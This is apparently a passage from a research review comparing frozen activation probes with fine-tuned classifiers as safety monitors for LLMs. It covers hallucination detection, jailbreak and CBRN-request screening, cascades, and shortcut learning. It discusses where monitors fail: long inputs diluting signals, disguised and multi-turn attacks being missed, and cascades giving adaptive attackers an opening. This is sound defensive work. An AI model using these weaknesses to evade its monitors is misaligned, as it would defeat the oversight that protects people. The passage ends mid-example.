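Other studies found almost no benefit from a nonlinear head. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes on 12 combinations of model and dataset. The two probes' AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 in all 12, and by at most 0.005 in ten of them.

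Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, examined why simple probes do so well. They computed a single direction by subtracting the average activation for factual examples from the average for hallucinated ones. Scoring examples along this direction alone gave an average AUROC of 0.834 across three models and three datasets. Removing the direction from the activations reduced a linear probe to chance. A probe using all dimensions, with a penalty on large weights, reached 0.952 and matched or beat 12 more complicated designs.

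Adding the penalty raised the probe's score by 0.024, from 0.928. That increase is more than half of LoRA's gain on LongFact, so a comparison with a poorly tuned probe can make adaptation look more useful than it is.

Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to paired examples, a controlled setting in which the model processes prepared factual and hallucinated texts. They suggest that Liang and Wang may have found a different result because scoring tokens in free-form answers is harder. Obeso and colleagues found that LoRA helps with that same task. None of these studies compared a linear probe, an MLP probe and LoRA on the same data, so it is unclear how much of LoRA's gain a better head could achieve.

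A larger frozen backbone can also compete with a fine-tuned detector. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) studied answers that a model writes from supplied documents. They passed each finished answer and its documents through a separate frozen model and trained a linear probe on the average activation over the answer. On RAGTruth, a dataset with human labels for unsupported content, probes on four models scored between 0.879 and 0.894. LettuceDetect-large, a detector fine-tuned on the same training data, scored 0.864.

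This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the probes' backbones have 3 to 14 billion parameters and LettuceDetect-large has 396 million. The fine-tuned detector also did better at the default threshold of 0.5, with an F1 score of 0.792 against 0.763 for the best probe. F1 combines precision with the share of unsupported answers caught.

Much of the probes' success came from information that was already linearly accessible in the frozen backbones. Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same four frozen models whether an answer contained unsupported content, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, and each model's probe beat that model's own verdict by at least 0.166. Poor written verdicts therefore don't show that a backbone needs training. Averaging the best probe's score with LettuceDetect's raised AUROC to 0.924 and F1 to 0.820,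 so the two detectors evidently make different mistakes.

### Limiting the effect on the monitored model's answers

To limit LoRA's side effects on the monitored model's answers, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

(1 − λ) × monitor loss + λ × penalty

They tried two penalties. One was the ordinary language-modelling loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token of the training text. The other was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's and is zero if the two sets are identical.

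The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The KL column is the average divergence per token on answers to 750 general chat prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answer to the original's. MMLU measures knowledge and reasoning, and the last column is AUROC on LongFact.

| Monitor | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
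| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

At λ = 0.5, the KL penalty removed about 96% of the divergence and kept about 90% of LoRA's gain in AUROC. Most of the main experiments used a weak language-modelling penalty (λ = 0.01), which did not protect answer quality and left the 8B model with a win rate of only 34.4%. A builder who wants both the detection gain and the original answer quality should expect results closer to the last row.

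The language-modelling penalty is less dependable because it doesn't compare the adapted model with the original. The model can reduce this loss by fitting the training text more closely, which may move its outputs further from the original's. For example, increasing λ from 0.01 to 0.5 raised the KL divergence from 0.050 to 0.061.

Obeso and colleagues measured the trade-off on only one model, and none of the three quality measures tests whether the adapted model still refuses harmful requests. The average divergence could also be low despite large changes on a few unusual prompts.

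Some of the changes might be welcome. With a weak penalty and the head on the final layer, the adapted models sometimes gave more cautious answers. In one example, the original 70B model confidently named the wrong referee. The adapted model also gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm the answer. Obeso and colleagues describe these examples as anecdotal.

They also used KL-penalized monitors to stop an answer once any token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, this raised the 70B model's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 28% to 50%. However, the share of questions it attempted fell from 76% to 19%, so it gave fewer than half as many correct answers. An adapted monitor can thus have a high AUROC and still block too many correct answers to be acted on automatically.

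A builder can avoid the effect on answers by running the adapted model as a separate monitor, but the text then has to go through a second model. When Obeso and colleagues tested LoRA monitors on other models' answers, AUROC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04.

The switchable adapter from Greenewald and colleagues also leaves the model's answers unchanged, and it requires much less computation. If the text has 10,000 tokens and the check adds 20, producing the first token of the verdict takes roughly 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 attention operations, compared with about 10,020², or 100 million, for an ordinary LoRA adapter. Because the switchable adapter turns on only after the text, it suits checks on finished answers better than token-by-token monitoring.

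### How many layers need training?

If the frozen layers already contain the information a monitor needs, a small change near the output should be enough to let the monitor use it. Cunningham and colleagues tested this for prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained their monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts, following written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Some prompts were also altered, for example by translating them, encoding them in a cipher or inserting them into a jailbreak template.

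They trained three kinds of linear probe on the largest model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family:

- The mean probe uses the average activation over the whole prompt.
- The moving-average probe trains in the same way but in use takes the peak of a running average of the token scores, with half the weight on the newest score.
- The suffix probe adds a question after the prompt, asking whether it contains harmful biological information, and uses the activation at the last token.

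They also retrained the final 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers of the same model and left the earlier layers frozen. For comparison, they fully trained four smaller models from the same family, which cost about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the largest model.

The harmful test set included about 4,000 dangerous questions under familiar and new transformations. Another 2,500 prompts came from people who had successfully attacked other Claude models. Many of the harmless prompts were chosen to look harmful, so false positive rates were probably higher than in ordinary traffic.

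The suffix and moving-average probes performed about equally well, ranking between the fully trained models with 2% and 9% overhead. The mean probe did worse than even the smallest of these models. Retraining one layer worked as well as the model with 25% overhead, with an estimated overhead of about 4%. That estimate is only illustrative, because Anthropic does not disclose its model sizes.

The suffix probe and the one-layer monitor come closest to a controlled comparison. Both use the largest model and add a question to the prompt, but only the one-layer monitor changes the model's weights. Its clear lead suggests that the earlier layers contained useful information that a linear probe couldn't fully extract. The one-layer monitor also gave its verdict as a word instead of using a new linear head, so the retrained layer may not account for the whole difference.

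In Cunningham and colleagues' experiment, most of the benefit of adaptation came from retraining a single layer. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The monitors with 2 to 16 retrained layers performed slightly below the fully trained version of the largest model, and the differences among them were within the variation between runs.

A builder who chose monitors by validation loss would have rejected some of the best ones for unfamiliar attacks. Training went through the data only once, so the final 100 batches served as new examples from the training distribution. On these examples, the partly retrained monitors had much higher losses than fully trained models that performed equally well on the test set, and losses similar to those of much smaller models with far worse test results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger backbone helped the monitors generalize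 in ways that the training distribution didn't reveal.

Monitors that use little compute were also useful as the first stage of a cascade. For harmless prompts, the cascade's total compute is that of the first stage plus that of the second multiplied by the share of prompts passed on. If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the largest model and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a second stage that uses as much as the largest model, the total is 5.1% of the largest model's compute. Cunningham and colleagues cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing detection, using either the moving-average probe or the one-layer monitor as the first stage.

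The evaluation included no adaptive attacks. The people who wrote the attack prompts were targeting other models and knew nothing about these monitors. An attacker who could test prompts against a particular monitor might change the ranking. A cascade also gives such an attacker an extra opening, because a prompt that the lightweight first stage misses never reaches the second.

### Training for detection or for another task

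Fine-tuning changes a model's features, but there is no particular reason to expect it to make a monitor's classes easier to separate unless the training objective rewards that. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, fine-tuned three models to answer questions from three datasets, using LoRA and two related methods. They then trained linear probes to tell whether the models' answers were correct. The figures below are the probes' AUROCs before and after LoRA, using the best layer in each case.

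| Model | NQ-Open | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.753 → 0.722 | 0.809 → 0.864 | 0.710 → 0.769 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.775 → 0.728 | 0.867 → 0.868 | 0.781 → 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.760 → 0.727 | 0.856 → 0.865 | 0.736 → 0.741 |

Detection got worse on NQ-Open for every model and every fine-tuning method, and better on TriviaQA, though sometimes by less than 0.001. On SQuAD, the direction depended on the model. Fine-tuning also changed the answers that the probes classified, so lower scores may partly reflect harder cases and not just worse features.

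Detectors that use only a model's outputs improved more consistently. One such detector treats an answer as suspect if the model gave it a low probability. On TriviaQA, LoRA raised this detector's AUROC for Mistral-7B from 0.757 to 0.869, while the linear probe's stayed almost the same. Hu, Zhang and colleagues link such gains to less variation in the length of the models' answers, and they found no consistent improvement in how the activations encode correctness.

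Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, added detection to the training objective. They trained models to answer questions from supplied documents while an MLP head on the middle layer predicted which tokens lacked support. The total loss was

answer loss + λ × detection loss

with λ set to 1, and both parts trained the same LoRA adapters. The questions concerned facts from after the training of the models that supplied the answers, so those models could not rely on remembered facts. In about half of the questions, the documents did not contain the answer.

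Joint training on answers and a detection loss raised Llama-2-7B's AUROC from 0.789 to 0.896 for separating supported from unsupported tokens. LoRA training on correct answers alone did not improve separation for the models tested, and it reduced the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.737. The gain therefore probably came from the detection loss.

Joint training is meant to change what the monitored model writes. It cut the share of questions to which Llama-2-7B gave unsupported answers from 57% to 13%. Training on answers alone lowered the rate only to 44%. It made the model refuse more often, but it also raised the rate of unsupported answers from 43% to 61% on questions that the documents could answer. Joint training helped Qwen3-4B, a newer model, much less, lowering its rate from 5.6% to 3.6%.

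Qwen3-4B detected hallucinations almost as well when it was jointly trained to keep its ability to write answers. Ridder and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.927 with joint training and 0.931 when they trained the model only to detect. Detection-only training with the head moved to the last layer reached 0.937. They did not track the jointly trained models' performance on benchmarks unrelated to hallucination, so they could have missed side effects like the fall in MMLU that Obeso and colleagues measured.

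The labels also affected which errors the monitors detected on new data. Ridder and colleagues compared their Qwen3-4B monitor with a KL-penalized LoRA monitor from Obeso and colleagues on further questions. When the documents contradicted well-known facts, Ridder's monitor scored 0.938 and Obeso's scored 0.851. Without documents, Ridder's scored 0.693 and Obeso's scored 0.723. The monitors use different base models, which may explain part of the gap, but the pattern matches their training labels. Ridder and colleagues labelled tokens by comparing them with the documents, while Obeso and colleagues checked entities against the web.

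## How do frozen probes compare with fine-tuned monitors in deployed systems?

A company that monitors live traffic pays for every token its monitor processes. It already runs a large model to produce the answers, so its realistic options are usually a probe on that model or a separate fine-tuned model small enough to afford. In published comparisons, good probes detect about as much as small or medium-sized language models and add almost no computation. Combining a probe with a language model often works better than using either alone, and Anthropic's production system uses both. The effect of freezing itself is harder to judge, because the probe and the model it is compared with usually differ in several other ways.

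### Scoring an answer while the model is writing it

A monitor that blocks harmful answers has to score them as the model writes them, but training labels often cover a whole exchange (the user's messages and the model's answer). If a builder gives every token the label of its exchange, the harmless opening of a harmful exchange gets labelled harmful too. When a harmful and a harmless exchange share an opening, ordinary cross-entropy then pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared words, even though they contain nothing harmful.

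*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a linear probe that Anthropic's researchers designed to address this problem. For each token t, they joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector. The probe turns this vector into a logit z_t, the input to the sigmoid. The researchers also changed the training loss in two ways.

One change is logit smoothing, which replaces each logit with the average of the latest 16:

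z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If fifteen tokens have logits of −2 and one has a stray logit of 8, the stray token alone would score 0.9997, but the average logit is −1.375, which gives a score of only 0.20. Harmful content usually runs over many tokens, so it still raises the average. In deployment, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead, because that requires storing only one number between tokens.

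The other change is a softmax-weighted loss:

loss = Σ w_t × (cross-entropy at t), where w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

The weights add up to 1, and the positions with the highest logits get most of the weight. A smaller temperature τ concentrates the weight further. The researchers used τ = 1.

Suppose an exchange has three positions with smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 2, which get weights of 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.17, whereas a plain average over the positions would give 2.07. The weighted loss therefore barely penalizes the probe for its low scores on the first two positions. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 2.10 and the plain average is 0.74. The weighted loss thus penalizes a confident false alarm heavily, which suits a system where a single flag stops the answer.

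Attacks succeeded most often against a probe trained without either change. Each change alone lowered the success rate, and the two together lowered it most. Probes did worse with windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens, and when they used fewer layers.

### Detection against fine-tuned models

Anthropic's researchers compared this probe with two fine-tuned classifiers, which also score an answer together with the conversation before it. One was made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of that size. The researchers tested the monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the training data came from these red-teamers. They set each monitor's threshold to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection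 of real chatbot conversations.

The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the Haiku classifier. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. The true rate may be higher, because an attack counted as stopped if the monitor flagged the exchange at any point, even late in the answer.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. This difference doesn't show up when the threshold is set on WildChat, presumably because few ordinary conversations resemble a biologist's questions. A builder whose users are scientists would need to set the threshold on requests like theirs.

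A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 also supplied the frozen probe's training labels. These were soft labels, which are probabilities such as 0.8 instead of a plain yes or no. However, yes-or-no labels from the researchers' synthetic data gave similar performance, so a builder without a large fine-tuned classifier may lose little.

Probes did less well against fine-tuned models in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which has the broader target of detecting conversations where a wrong answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The researchers used about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o to train attention probes on Llama-3.3-70B and to fully fine-tune four smaller models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The six test datasets came from other sources and included medical records, tool-use requests and discussions of mental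 health.

The 70B probe had an average AUROC of 0.916, higher than the fine-tuned 1B models and the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the largest prompted models did better. Prompted models classify text by following an instruction, with no training for the task. The paper gives two averages for the prompted 70B model, 0.929 and 0.970, both above the probe's. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

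The study also allows a comparison on a single backbone, Llama-3.1-8B. A probe on the frozen model scored 0.887, while the fine-tuned model scored above the 70B probe's 0.916. Fine-tuning therefore raised the score by about 0.03 or more on data from new sources, where feature distortion should do the most damage. Some of that difference could come from the choice of layer, because the fine-tuned model's head used the final layer, while the probe used a layer chosen by cross-validation. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that a frozen backbone will generalize better.

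Fine-tuning results can depend heavily on the training recipe, as they did for Gemma-3-12B. It generalized worse than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and its results varied between random seeds. Changing how many batches the researchers combined before each weight update moved its AUROC on one dataset from below 0.7 to about 0.9. They suspected they had not tuned its settings enough, so the probe's win over this model is weak evidence about what a well-trained 12B monitor could do.

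Freezing the backbone didn't prevent the probe from learning shortcuts. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, adding 32 labelled examples from the test sources raised the probes' average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any other monitor in the study. The original synthetic examples remained useful even with 256 new ones. The fine-tuned models did not receive this extra data, and might have improved as much or more with it. Labelled examples from deployment are worth collecting whichever kind of monitor a builder chooses.

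### Long inputs and prompted monitors

Google's probes for Gemini failed at first on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on 3,175 short prompts and conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested some of the probes on requests surrounded by large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. An attention probe missed 88% of the cyberattack requests in long prompts, compared with 10% of those in short ones.

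Attention weights only partly prevent a long input from diluting the signal. Suppose a request has 20 revealing tokens, each with 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. These tokens have about 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only about 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Kramár and colleagues' solution, MultiMax, uses the highest value in place of the average:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

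Here y_j is token j's activation vector after a small MLP, and each head h has its own trained direction v_h. Adding ordinary tokens can no longer lower the score. But a longer text is more likely to contain a harmless token with a high value, so false alarms can rise. A less extreme design computes attention-weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest one.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
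|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax in training and use | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long training inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

All but the last of these probes were trained only on short inputs. Adding long inputs to the training data worked well but made training 22 times as expensive, mainly because the activations no longer fitted into the accelerators' memory. The 10-token design performed nearly as well without that expense, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further experiments.

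The failure therefore came mostly from how the head combined tokens. The frozen activations contained enough information to detect the attacks, and a better head could use it. The result may also exaggerate the weakness of linear probes. On a separate set of public tasks, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. They think their training setup suited larger heads better.

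They compared the selected probe with three Gemini models that received a written instruction to detect cyberattacks. The table shows two of them.

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
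| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 27.4% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 41.8% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% | 55.4% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 2.64% | 2.04% | 3.71% |

The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because almost all real traffic is harmless. The probe beat Flash-Lite on this measure and came close to Flash. It did better on known jailbreaks and worse on disguised attacks, so a different mix of attacks could change the ranking. According to the paper's text, one version of the probe outperforms all the language models, but the results table lists that version's error as 2.50%, higher than Flash's.

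None of the language models in this comparison was fine-tuned. Flash has the same weights whether a probe reads its activations or a prompt asks it for a verdict, so comparing the two methods shows nothing about the effect of training the backbone. The probes also had the advantage of learning from examples of the task. Kramár and colleagues chose the best of 100 random starts for each probe design and could adjust each probe's threshold, whereas the prompted models gave only a yes-or-no decision. Trying eight other prompts brought no significant improvement, but fine-tuning Flash on the same examples might have helped more.

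### Why combinations do better

Two monitors can be more accurate together if they make different mistakes. Suppose that their logits have errors with the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of

s × √((1 + ρ)/2)

At a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.97s, so averaging barely helps. At 0.5, it is 0.87s.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than the two fine-tuned classifiers did. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's logits stopped substantially more attacks than using either monitor alone. Averaging the two fine-tuned classifiers' logits helped only modestly and required much more computation.

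The researchers chose the weights for each pair by minimizing successful attacks on the test set, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data. This probably matters little for the probe paired with the Haiku classifier, because equal weights were close to the best.

Combining a probe with a weaker fine-tuned monitor can also work better than using the probe alone. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, averaging the probe's scores with those of a less accurate fine-tuned 1B model improved on both. Averaging them with the scores of a prompted version of the same 1B model did much worse than the probe alone, so the second monitor has to be reasonably accurate to help.

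A cascade gets some of the same benefit without running both monitors on every conversation. The cascade in the high-stakes study sent only the conversations nearest the probe's median score to a language model, then averaged the two scores. When it sent 40% of conversations to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, it performed as well as running that model on all of them.

Their rule worked because half the test examples were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary. In real traffic, where very few requests are harmful, the median request would be plainly harmless. The researchers don't recommend this rule for deployment. A deployed cascade should instead forward requests whose scores are unusually high or near the decision threshold.

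Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that accepts the probe's classification when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sends the remaining prompts to a prompted Gemini model. With Gemini Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly 1/50 of the inference cost. The size of the improvement is uncertain because most of the error bars overlap and Kramár and colleagues drew the cost curve from the test data.

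A cascade can outperform its strongest monitor without averaging any scores. Cunningham and colleagues saw a slight improvement when they ran a low-compute monitor before a fully fine-tuned classifier. They suggest that the first stage removed many harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged, while removing few harmful ones.

### Running costs and results in production

Once the monitored model has processed the text, the attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B adds about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. An 8B language model takes about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. A probe that uses every layer needs more operations, but still far fewer than a separate model. For a 27B model, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates 377,000 operations per token for an all-layer probe, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4B model.

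When the first stage is a probe, almost all of a cascade's compute therefore goes to the second stage. Before using probes, Anthropic built a cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, this cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. With a probe as the first stage and 5.5% of traffic going to the second, the total falls to about 0.055, which accounts for the eightfold reduction that Anthropic's researchers report.

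In the production system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The final score is

0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The probe thus has slightly more influence than the fine-tuned classifier, even on the suspicious exchanges that both of them score.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, on real traffic but without acting on its decisions. It flagged 0.05% of traffic. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the classifier and 500 would end in a refusal.

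The researchers compared four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to the earlier system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
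| One fine-tuned exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.0, down from 23.7% for the original system.

The improvement in security is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. The cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The two systems also guarded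 different Claude models. The results are consistent with the probe making the system more secure, but also with it making no difference.

The probe also did not reduce refusals compared with the systems just before it. Both exchange-classifier systems without a probe had refusal rates slightly below the 0.05% of the system with the probe, though the researchers measured them over different periods. The 87% drop that Anthropic describes is relative to the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025.

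The 0.05% rate also depends on how cautious Anthropic chose to be. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026, a wider safety margin, accepting more false positives to be more confident of catching harmful requests. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced the false positives from its cyber safeguards, but these safeguards still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

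OpenAI has adopted a similar structure. SecurityWeek says the company's multistage monitoring system applies activation classifiers to every token a model generates and escalates anomalies. According to the security company NeuralTrust, two GPT-5.6 models also have activation classifiers that can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

### What the comparisons leave open

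These studies can help a builder choose between complete systems, but they rarely show whether freezing the backbone caused a result.

| Study | Frozen probe's backbone | Compared with | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Claude Sonnet 4 | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and a smaller model | Same pool of exchanges, but the probe used about a quarter of them, with soft labels |
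| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted Gemini models | 3,175 examples for the probe, none for the prompted models |
| *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* | Llama-3.3-70B | Fine-tuned models of 1B to 12B, prompted models of 1B to 70B | Same synthetic examples for probes and fine-tuned models, deployment examples for probes only |

The size of the underlying model alone could explain much of a probe's success. A larger model may represent a dangerous request more clearly, which would help any monitor built on it. The high-stakes results hint at this, because the 70B probe and the prompted 70B model both did much better than the other monitors on Aya Redteaming, a multilingual set of harmful prompts. The researchers suggest that judgments on this dataset may vary by model. They could not fine-tune the 70B model for technical reasons, so the study has no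 fine-tuned monitor of that size.

Small fine-tuned models may also be weaker baselines than they need to be. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, the smaller Claude models had each trained on an amount of data proportional to their size. The researchers point out that a small model intended for heavy use could train on much more data, or learn from a larger model's outputs, and that this might favour small models over probes.

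The probe also uses the activations that produce the answer, while a separate classifier has only the text. This might explain why their errors differ, but so might their different backbones, or the difference between a linear head and a fully trained network. To isolate the effect of access to the monitored model, a researcher could train the same kind of probe on that model and on another frozen model of similar quality, then combine each probe with the same fine-tuned classifier.

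The few comparisons that use the same backbone for both methods favour training it. On the largest model in Cunningham and colleagues' study, both full fine-tuning and retraining just the last layer detected more than a linear probe. Fine-tuning also outperformed probes on Llama-3.1-8B in the high-stakes study. Probes still have an economic advantage, because a fully fine-tuned copy of a large model costs about as much to run as the original.

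Anthropic could also have made this comparison on Claude Sonnet 4, because the classifier that supplied the probe's soft labels was a fine-tuned version of the model whose activations the probe used. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't report how many of the 7,000 attacks that classifier would have stopped.

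## Does freezing the backbone protect a monitor from narrow training data?

Freezing a backbone preserves its features, but it doesn't control which of them a probe uses. If all the malicious training prompts come from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, a probe can classify them perfectly by recognizing which dataset each prompt came from. Testing it on more prompts from the same datasets can't reveal the problem. Probes on frozen backbones usually do worse on datasets left out of training, and in extreme cases they miss nearly every attack.

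### How a probe learns where a prompt came from

Many public datasets of attacks contain no harmless examples, so builders take harmless text from elsewhere. Mosscap, for example, consists entirely of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gave every Mosscap prompt the same opening instructions, which tell the chatbot the password. Any feature that responds to those instructions therefore predicts the malicious label perfectly. The Enron collection of company emails is entirely harmless, so features typical of office email can predict the harmless label.

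Suppose that a frozen backbone supplies two features. The first, s, depends on a prompt's format and is 3 in the malicious dataset and −3 in the harmless one. The second, m, depends on intent and is 1 for malicious prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Both predict the training labels perfectly. Each training step adds a multiple of (3, 1) to the probe's weights, so with equal numbers of each class and weights that start at zero, the score is always proportional to

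3s + m

A malicious prompt in the harmless dataset's format scores 3 × (−3) + 1 = −8, so the probe labels it harmless. The backbone represents intent correctly, and a head that used only m would have labeled the prompt correctly. Ordinary training doesn't favor that head unless the data include counterexamples, such as harmless prompts in the malicious format.

Publicly available safety datasets contain many such cues. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained classifiers that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. On 14 public datasets, these classifiers had AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00.

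### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that an AI agent processes, such as emails or tool outputs. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the resulting 17 were entirely malicious, five were entirely harmless and six were mixed.

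The main monitor was a linear probe on the last token of the user's message. Fomin tested it with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the shuffled prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Fomin also used leave-one-dataset-out testing, training the probe on 16 datasets and testing it on the 17th. *Latent Undertow* used this method too.

| Backbone | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
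|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger frozen backbone, didn't solve the problem, scoring 0.910 on left-out datasets.

The losses varied widely. On Jayavibhav, a mixed dataset of jailbreaks and injected instructions, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the training data contained no prompts from that dataset. On SafeGuard, another mixed dataset, it fell from 97.9% to 96.7%. Results for one backbone don't reliably predict those for another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the tool-output attacks in InjecAgent, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

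Some of the fall in AUROC may come from how Fomin calculated it. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and the pooled AUROC compares those scores directly, even if one probe tends to give higher scores than another. David and Fomin (2026) used a similar test in *Prompted to Discriminate*, and for this reason they trust differences between methods more than absolute values. Accuracy within each dataset avoids this problem, but it also fell, by an average of 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets, so datasets with only one class can't explain the whole gap.

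Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of a kind of attack. When Fomin left out both datasets of harmful requests at once, accuracy on them fell to 44.6%, compared with 71.1% when one of the two remained in training. A probe can therefore fail on a new dataset because it learned a shortcut, because it never saw anything similar, or for both reasons.

### Do shortcuts cause the gap?

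The frozen activations contain a lot of information about which dataset a prompt came from. A linear classifier trained on Llama's final-layer activations identified the dataset with 89.1% accuracy, compared with about 6% for random guessing among 18 datasets. Accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that converts each activation vector into a much longer list of features that are mostly zero and often easier to interpret.

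To find out which SAE features the monitor used as shortcuts, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset:

r_j = min over i of (w_j without dataset i) / (w_j with all datasets)

Here w_j is the weight of feature j, and r_j is its coefficient retention. In this invented example, both features start with a weight of 2.0:

| Training data | Weight of feature A | Weight of feature B |
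|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Without Enron | 1.9 | 2.1 |
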